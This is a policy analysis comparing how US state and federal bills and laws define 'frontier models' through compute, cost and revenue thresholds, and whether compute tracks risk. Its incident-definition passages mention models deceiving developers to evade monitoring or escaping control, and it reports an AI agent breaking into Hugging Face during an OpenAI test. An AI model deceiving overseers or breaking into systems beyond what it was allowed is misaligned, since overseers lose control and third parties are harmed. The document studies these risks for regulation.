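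The training data can matter as much as the amount of compute. If the developer had used the same 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train mainly on protein sequences, the model would have been at 500 times the biological threshold in Biden's order. In the EU it might fall outside the category altogether, because the presumption applies only to general-purpose models, and a model that only handles proteins is hard to describe as one. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would still exempt it.

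### What a change of label alters

Changing a rule's label need not change which models it covers. A general-purpose language model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would be subject to reporting as a dual-use foundation model under Biden's interim rule, and would count as an advanced artificial intelligence system in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and a frontier model in the House draft. Its developer might have quite different duties under each, but those duties come from other clauses and would not change if the drafters swapped the names. A shared label also guarantees very little, as the two uses of "frontier model" in June 2026 show.

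Labels matter more when a text doesn't define them. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that courts in many countries read an undefined legal term in its ordinary sense, which may differ from the sense specialists intend. The accord's phrase about companies "deploying frontier models" could cause this problem. Arnold & Porter warns that such voluntary commitments can end up in contracts and in arguments about what counts as reasonable care, even for companies that didn't sign. A judge might then have to decide whether a company that only runs an older model for its customers is deploying a frontier one.

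A label can also affect what people notice before anyone drafts a rule. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites work by Murdick and others, who found that how people define AI research affects measures of which country is ahead. These terms could plausibly have a similar effect, though this is an analogy from research on a different question. An official asked to list "dual-use" models will probably start with weapons, and one asked about "systemic risk" may start with how many businesses depend on a model.

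Changing official terms also creates practical problems. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns of complications if federal terms diverge from those in state laws and international standards. Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully when writing to agencies, because the executive branch has said it "will not acknowledge" the old terms, while statutes and existing contracts still use them.

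The September order has so far not changed the scope of any federal law. It directed the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition of "Super Intelligence" by late November 2026 and to assess whether that definition should replace the existing definition of AI. Only Congress could make that change. If Congress adopted a definition limited to the most capable systems, laws that now cover simpler programs as artificial intelligence could stop applying to them.

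## How laws and bills define a frontier model

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill to define a frontier model, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills use the figure of 10^26 operations from Biden's order but combine it with other tests in different ways. Later bills in other states and in Congress reuse much of SB 53's wording, sometimes with changes that are easy to miss.

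### SB 1047: from "or" to "and"

SB 1047 would have regulated "covered models". *Legal Considerations* quotes the version that the California Senate passed in May 2024, which covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Under this second test, the bill would still cover a model if better algorithms gave it the same performance with a fifth of the compute.

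Opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the State Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance test and added a cost test. It covered only models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, at average cloud prices when training began.

Joining two tests with "or" can only widen a category, because a model that fails one test may still pass the other. Joining them with "and" can only narrow it. Three hypothetical models show the difference:

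| Model | May 2024 draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $150 million | Covered | Covered |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, costing $40 million, but as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $60 million because computing has become cheaper | Covered | Not covered |

*Legal Considerations* points out that the cost test changed nothing in the short term, since training a model above 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. The test would have mattered once computing became cheaper. A cost of $100 million for 10^26 operations is $1 per 10^18 operations. If that price fell to 50 cents, a model would need 2 × 10^26 operations to be covered, and at 10 cents it would need 10^27.

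The cost test might soon have started to exclude models above the compute threshold. Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 imply that 10^26 operations take about 49 million hours on an H100 chip. At that speed, the exclusions would start once the chips rented for less than about $2 an hour.

From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only a new statute could have changed the $100 million cost threshold. The agency might have lowered the compute threshold to cover an efficient new model and still missed it because it cost less than $100 million to train. *Legal Considerations* describes the May draft as guarding against covering too few models and the final text as guarding against covering too many.

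Under the final text, a fine-tuned version of a covered model was also a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

### Who counts as a frontier developer under SB 53

SB 53 has no cost test for models, so a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model however little it cost. But SB 53 covers only foundation models, which leaves out purely scientific models. SB 1047 would have included them because it referred to any AI model.

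In AGORA's copy of the Act, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has used or intends to use the required amount of compute. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, months before anyone can test the model.

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't treat fine-tuning separately, so the words about what the person "has used" matter when a company fine-tunes an existing model. If a small company fine-tunes an open-weight frontier model with 10^24 operations, the total compute behind the new model is above 10^26, but the company is probably not a frontier developer because it supplied only a tiny part of that compute.

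The Act applies a financial test only to sort developers into two tiers. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue needn't come from AI.

Every frontier developer must:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions;
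- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a frontier AI framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
- summarise in each model's report its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played;
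- send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of the risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue can therefore release a model without publishing any assessment of whether it is dangerous.

### What SB 53 means by "catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to meet two conditions. The first is about size. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it, in a single incident. The second condition is that the incident involves the model doing one of three things:

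- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

*California's SB 53*, an explainer from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists the size of the harm and the three kinds of conduct as alternatives. The statute requires both, which makes the definition much narrower.

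For example, suppose an AI agent acting on its own steals $2,000 from each of 600,000 people in one automated fraud. The loss is $1.2 billion, the conduct would be theft if a person did it, and nobody was supervising, so the risk of such an event could count as catastrophic. If a criminal directed the agent throughout, the risk probably wouldn't count, since there would be human oversight. The same losses from a hundred unconnected frauds wouldn't count either, because none would reach $1 billion.

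The Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government and harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill.

SB 53 also narrowly defines the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. Theft of a frontier model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so SB 53 would not by itself require a developer to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially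 increased catastrophic risk.

### What the legislature removed from SB 53

SB 53 was broader when it reached the Assembly. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already passed it by ten votes to none when the sponsors narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns. The committee's September 2025 analysis lists the changes, which include these:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
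|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Foundation models below the compute threshold | Partly covered | Not covered |
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories included events without harm | Mostly limited to actual harm |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
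| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Changes to the definition of a covered developer | Regulations by the Attorney General | Recommendations by the Department of Technology |

The last change may matter most in the long run, because the Attorney General could have altered the law's coverage by regulation, whereas the Department of Technology can only advise the legislature, which must then pass an amendment. Each year the department must make recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

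Under SB 53, the department should consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the Act's purposes. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. The current definition is simple and developers can apply it before training, but outsiders cannot easily verify it, as the uncertainty over Claude Opus 4's training compute shows.

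The department's instructions also show that the legislature meant "frontier" in the relative sense, because they say the definition should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The figure of 10^26 is a fixed stand-in for that frontier, and the legislature evidently expected to revise the figure. In the Act's findings, legislators also accepted that models behind the frontier might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and might require another law.

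### New York, Illinois and Utah

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied only to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million on compute. A laboratory with no customers could be large under this test but not under California's.

New York's 2025 version also prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". SB 53 has no such ban. However, New York's harm test was harder to meet. "Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer's conduct also had to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of that conduct. SB 53 requires only that the model contribute materially to the harm.

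The March 2026 amendments brought the RAISE Act's definitions close to those in SB 53. They replaced the spending test with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue, so a company that spends heavily on training but has less revenue than that no longer counts as large.

Illinois passed its own frontier law, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office groups SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as closely related statutes on frontier safety, but they may still use different thresholds.

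Utah's bill HB 286 copied California's figures. It would have applied to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed".

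### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office shows that the draft defines many of the same terms as SB 53: "foundation model", "frontier developer", "large frontier developer", "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies the draft would subject to audits twice a year. The draft selects companies through its definitions, so that list is the outlet's reading of who would qualify.

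The 269-page draft covered subjects from teacher training to cybersecurity. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up. The rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other members.

Saxena writes that the FRONTIER Act would set obligations "according to what a system can do". The sponsors may have encouraged this reading, since the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls the bill a "risk-based framework". But the text that decides who is covered, in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), doesn't mention capability. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than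 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, just as in California. Money then sorts developers into three tiers, counted with their affiliates over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
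| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a framework; register with the government; commission a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A model's capabilities matter only once the rules cover its developer. A large developer must assess whether each of its models has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the government can restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A dangerous general-purpose model trained below the compute threshold falls outside the rules, as under Biden's interim threshold.

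Obernolte and Trahan kept SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic risk, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, but changed which conduct counts. They added cyber weapons to the four kinds of weapon in SB 53. They also replaced "expert-level assistance" with assistance "that is not publicly available", so even basic help counts if a person could not have got it elsewhere.

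The FRONTIER Act would define a critical safety incident much more broadly than SB 53 does. Stealing a model's parameters or losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. In July 2026 an agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during one of OpenAI's internal tests. If that was a loss of control, it would count as an incident under the FRONTIER Act, but it would count under SB 53 only if it led to death or bodily injury.

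The verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A model with a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm has an expected loss of $100 million, so it would pass if its expected benefits were greater than that. The test would let a very useful model pose more danger than a less useful one, and it depends on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well.

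Some of the FRONTIER Act's strongest powers apply to every tier of developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or its use of one, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The Secretary could therefore stop a start-up with no revenue, but only very large developers would need to retain a verification organisation, which would have to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours.

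The FRONTIER Act had not become law by the start of December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

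The next day Trahan published a summary of a revised version, but ten days later she still hadn't released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The reported changes would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. They don't alter the 10^26 threshold. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and any bill that Congress hasn't passed when the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced.

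### The AI Kill Switch Act

Another House bill from July 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act, uses cost and revenue thresholds instead of an operations count. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a system's training must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

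The cost test has the same weakness as the one in SB 1047, because systems would gradually drop out of the category as computing gets cheaper. The revenue test goes further and excludes any model that has only just gone on sale, whatever it can do.

Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but its definitions seem to exclude that incident. They cover only systems that a company offers to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI had not released the model involved, and the break-in began during a test.

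### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Politico revealed the bill on 16 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the proposals in the company's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises that framework as applying to a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A developer that met the spending threshold but had no sales would be covered, although it would fall outside the upper tiers of both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

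The draft uses California's figures for harm but a shorter list of causes. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. SB 53's definition also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and crimes that a model commits without oversight. The length of the list matters more in Anthropic's draft because it limits when the government can stop a model, whereas California's list mostly determines what companies must assess and report. Even if a model met the test, the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it.

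Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted to see in law. In his statement, quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi), he promised new wording on the role of the states and said that the company wants Commerce to be able to seek a court order against a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. That aim sounds broader than the draft's imminent-risk test.

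### Money tests and the power to update

The table compares five of these texts. It shows the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, because SB 53's figures are the better guide to the amended version.

| Text | Compute | Money test | Harm test | Who may update the definition, apart from the legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | More than 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | Government Operations Agency, for compute only |
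| SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million for the upper tier | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Nobody; the Department of Technology advises |
| RAISE Act, 2025 version | More than 10^26 | More than $100 million spent on compute | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | – |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | More than 10^26 | Revenue and AI spending over three years, for the two upper tiers | As in SB 53, with cyber weapons added | An Under Secretary of Commerce, who may only raise the thresholds |
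| Anthropic's framework and draft bill | "Very large" models | Annual AI revenue above $500 million, or annual AI research spending above $1 billion | As in SB 53, with fewer causes | – |

The compute thresholds are nearly identical, so the money tests account for most of the difference in who has heavy duties. Consider three hypothetical companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations:

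- A start-up has no revenue and has spent $4 billion on AI research over three years, including $1.5 billion in the last year. It is not large under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, but Anthropic's framework would cover it.
- A mid-sized AI company has earned $300 million a year for three years and spent $2 billion on AI development over the same period, spread evenly. It is large under the FRONTIER Act only.
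- A software company earns $600 million a year, mostly from older products, and has spent $400 million on AI over three years. It is large under SB 53 only.

All three would probably have counted as large developers under New York's 2025 version. The start-up's exclusion is the hardest to justify. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but a company with billions to spend on research can afford it too, and its lack of customers doesn't make its models safer.

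The tests also differ in how quickly they respond. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue jumps from $100 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 does not count as large until January 2028. The FRONTIER Act recalculates every month.

The power to update matters because both compute and money thresholds go out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. The review must consider progress in algorithms, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise it. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations were dangerous, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

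## Whether a training-compute line picks out the right models

A threshold of 10^26 operations may cover models that need no special supervision, or miss models that do. Researchers disagree about which mistake matters more, and some doubt that lawmakers should rely on training compute at all.

### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using a training-compute line. The argument starts from scaling laws, the experimental finding that a model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as developers add compute. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at other tasks. A more capable model can do more harm because people can misuse it in more ways and more people rely on it.

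Compute is also a practical measure, since developers can estimate it before training and a high threshold exempts most small companies. Developers have little to gain from cutting compute to stay below the threshold, because doing so usually produces a weaker model.

Large training runs are hard to hide from whoever supplies the computing power. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take roughly 10,000 chips running for a year. A cloud company could confirm that a customer had used that much computing power without learning how the customer's model works.

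Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, says that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that pattern holds, new dangers would probably appear first in models above a high threshold.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter, though they don't claim that it measures risk well. Developers of models above the line would have to notify the government and test those models. The test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. SB 53 works roughly this way.

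### The links from compute to capability and risk

A compute threshold uses training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Hooker (2024) challenged both proxies in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. At the time, she headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that builds language models.

As evidence on capability, Hooker notes that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data and better training methods.

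However, training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about as much compute as a 176-billion-parameter model if it is trained on 22 times as much text. Hooker's comparisons are therefore stronger evidence that parameter count is a poor guide to a model's ability than that compute is.

Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws reliably forecast how well a model will predict text, but a regulator wants to know when it will be able to help someone make a weapon. Some abilities, such as writing code, have improved predictably over a very wide range of compute, while others have improved erratically. Many published scaling laws are also based on fewer than 100 models. She found no scientific justification for 10^26 or 10^25 in the policies that adopted those thresholds.

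Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of SB 1047 saw its training-compute threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Nobody had found that models become dangerous at that threshold.

The lower threshold that Biden's order set for biological models is a small test of how well compute tracks risk. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that the model was riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

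On the link from capability to risk, Hooker points out that two models with the same training compute fall on the same side of a threshold even if only one has had safety training. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misrepresents existing regulations. Their reply works well against this example, because a regulator can't take a developer's word that its safety training worked, and a threshold used as a filter only identifies which developers' training to check.

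A training-compute threshold works less well as a filter when it misses dangerous models than when it catches harmless ones. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold does some unnecessary testing, and the results show that the model is harmless. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone gets hurt.

### How many models will exceed the threshold

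The number of models above 10^26 FLOP is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects it by estimating the size of the largest training runs and then how many other models will come close to them. The three scenarios differ mainly in how much money goes into AI and how many developers can keep up:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By the start of 2030 |
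|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | About 80 | 528 |

Epoch published these figures in May 2025, only three months after Grok 3 became the first model in its data set above 10^26. The wide gap between the scenarios is a better guide than any single number. Epoch counts only notable models, and it counts versions built on the same main training run as one model, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. A law that required a report on each version could cover many more models.

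The largest models would also far exceed the threshold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that on current trends the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as those of 2025. If Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the starting point, the largest models of 2030 would use about 5,000 times the compute of California's threshold.

Whether the threshold would cover too many models depends on what lawmakers meant by "frontier." If they meant the most advanced models of the time, most of the 235 would be wrongly included, because they would be far behind the leaders. If they meant dangerous models, one that deserved scrutiny in 2025 may still deserve it in 2030, however many better ones exist. Epoch's projection shows that a fixed threshold will stop identifying the leaders, but not that the additional models are safe.

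Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that a growing list of models would divert scarce government expertise from the most advanced systems. The problem is real but smaller than one would expect from the number of models. SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a few such companies could account for a large share of the models.

### How capable models can stay below the threshold

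A small change in training can move a model across a compute threshold. Take a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose a model is trained on 40 trillion tokens using 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below a threshold of 10^26. Training it on 42 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.008 × 10^26 and the model would be covered, although 5% more text would hardly make it more dangerous.

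Whether a model is covered also depends on which compute the law counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run, was thought to take 10–20% of total compute. If it takes 10% here, the 40-trillion-token model's total rises to about 1.07 × 10^26. SB 53 counts post-training by the developer, so the model would be covered. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1%. Under that rule, the model would not be covered.

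Other uses of compute are harder to classify. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or count work twice when a failed run restarts from an earlier point. Heim and Koessler think the details matter little because the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 10% counting error equals less than a month's growth. That is reasonable for a regulator watching the whole industry, but it doesn't help a company that needs to know whether the law covers its model.

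#### Efficiency

A more serious problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Even *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which recommends regulating AI through compute, predicts that progress in hardware and software will make many such measures less effective.

If training efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP takes a twenty-seventh as much after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^24. Published estimates of the rate vary. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14.

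| Assumption | Improvement per year | Compute needed after three years for what once took 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 16 months | 1.7 times | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Triples in efficiency every year | 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10^23 |

The answers from the slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of about 30. But even at the slowest rate, the model would fall well below California's threshold within three years, and at the threefold rate it would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after just over two years. These rates describe general performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous capability may fall faster or more slowly.

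Lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would cover an efficient new model that matched the capabilities of an older one trained with 10^26 FLOP. It would also cover GPT-4, which was much less capable despite being trained with more compute than the new model in 2023, so a threshold based on compute alone can't include the new model and leave out GPT-4.

#### Distillation

A small model trained on a larger model's answers gains some of the larger model's ability without repeating its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this could keep capable models below regulatory thresholds.

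OpenAI's small reasoning models show how capable a small model can be. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe o1-mini, released in September 2024, as better than many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and they think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. A Microsoft paper put o1-mini's size at 100 billion parameters, though the figure may be wrong. By the rule of thumb, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used.

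A legislator could add the teacher's training compute to the student's, but that would cover almost any small model that had learned from a frontier one, including harmless ones. The EU's AI Act is narrower. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, counts the compute used to generate artificial training data but not the compute used to train the teacher.

#### Compute spent on answering

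OpenAI's o1 performed better when it had longer to reason before answering. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If it writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much compute on the question, but its training compute stays the same.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that inference scaling threatens the whole strategy of regulating by training compute, because a model below a threshold might perform as well as one above it. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, likened the benefit of reasoning to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. That seems too optimistic as a general rule. The paper reproduces a chart in which performance kept improving as compute rose 10,000-fold, but warns that a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold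 increase.

If the threshold also counted the compute used to answer queries, a model's legal status would depend on how each customer used it, and the developer couldn't know the total before release. The paper suggests that a second, lower threshold for training compute might keep the approach workable by covering models that become more capable when people use a lot of compute to answer queries.

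Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that enlarging the main training run was ceasing to be the main way to improve models. If so, regulators could no longer roughly predict a model's capabilities from its training inputs. Companies have nevertheless continued to train very large models, such as Grok 4. Training compute still matters, but it explains less of the difference between models than it did in 2023.

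All these techniques also help the developers with the most compute, who can apply a better training method to their largest model and let it reason for longer. So a fixed threshold may well still cover the first model with a new dangerous capability, as Transformer predicted, but it may miss later models that reach the same capability with less training compute.

### Newsom's veto and the supercomputer precedent

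Newsom made a version of the under-inclusion argument in his message vetoing SB 1047. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so, and that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system and whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

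He was right that a model can be dangerous without a huge training run, particularly in biology. That supports adding rules for specialised models, but it doesn't show that large general-purpose models should have none. Legislators had already removed the test that would have covered cheaper models with the same general performance, though even that test would probably have missed a small model that was good only at biology.

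Newsom later signed SB 53, although it has no provision for smaller models either, perhaps because it mainly requires disclosure.

The US export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s show how fixed thresholds can fail. *Legal Considerations* explains that the Clinton administration kept raising the speed threshold to protect the competitiveness of American computer makers. Eventually the speed measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

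Raising the threshold dealt with the growing number of ordinary computers that exceeded it, but didn't help once the measure no longer identified the machines that mattered. AI regulators may face both problems at once, because more models will exceed 10^26 operations while training compute becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

### Measuring capability or impact instead

A working group that advised California on frontier AI policy in 2025 sorted possible thresholds into four kinds, according to what they measure:

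- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of making the model, including its training compute;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws;
- its impact, for example how many businesses use it.

The group advised lawmakers to choose a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule. A count of users suits a rule about widespread dependence on one model, and the EU uses such a count to regulate the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users there. A user count would not work for a rule about testing before release, because the model has no users yet.

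A capability threshold is closer to what most supporters of frontier regulation care about, and better algorithms don't make it obsolete. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on the capabilities these laws are meant to address.

The drawback of a capability threshold is that somebody has to measure the capabilities first. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a developer whose duties began only when it found a dangerous capability would have a reason not to look for one. They note that such capabilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. This is a good argument against using capability as the only threshold, but the incentive not to look is much weaker if a law already requires testing above a certain amount of compute, as Heim and Koessler propose.

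Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in efficiency. If a new method is three times as efficient as the old one, a model trained with the new method on 4 × 10^25 FLOP counts as 1.2 × 10^26. This adjustment would distinguish a modern model from GPT-4, but regulators would have to agree on how much more efficient each company's methods were, and companies guard that information closely.

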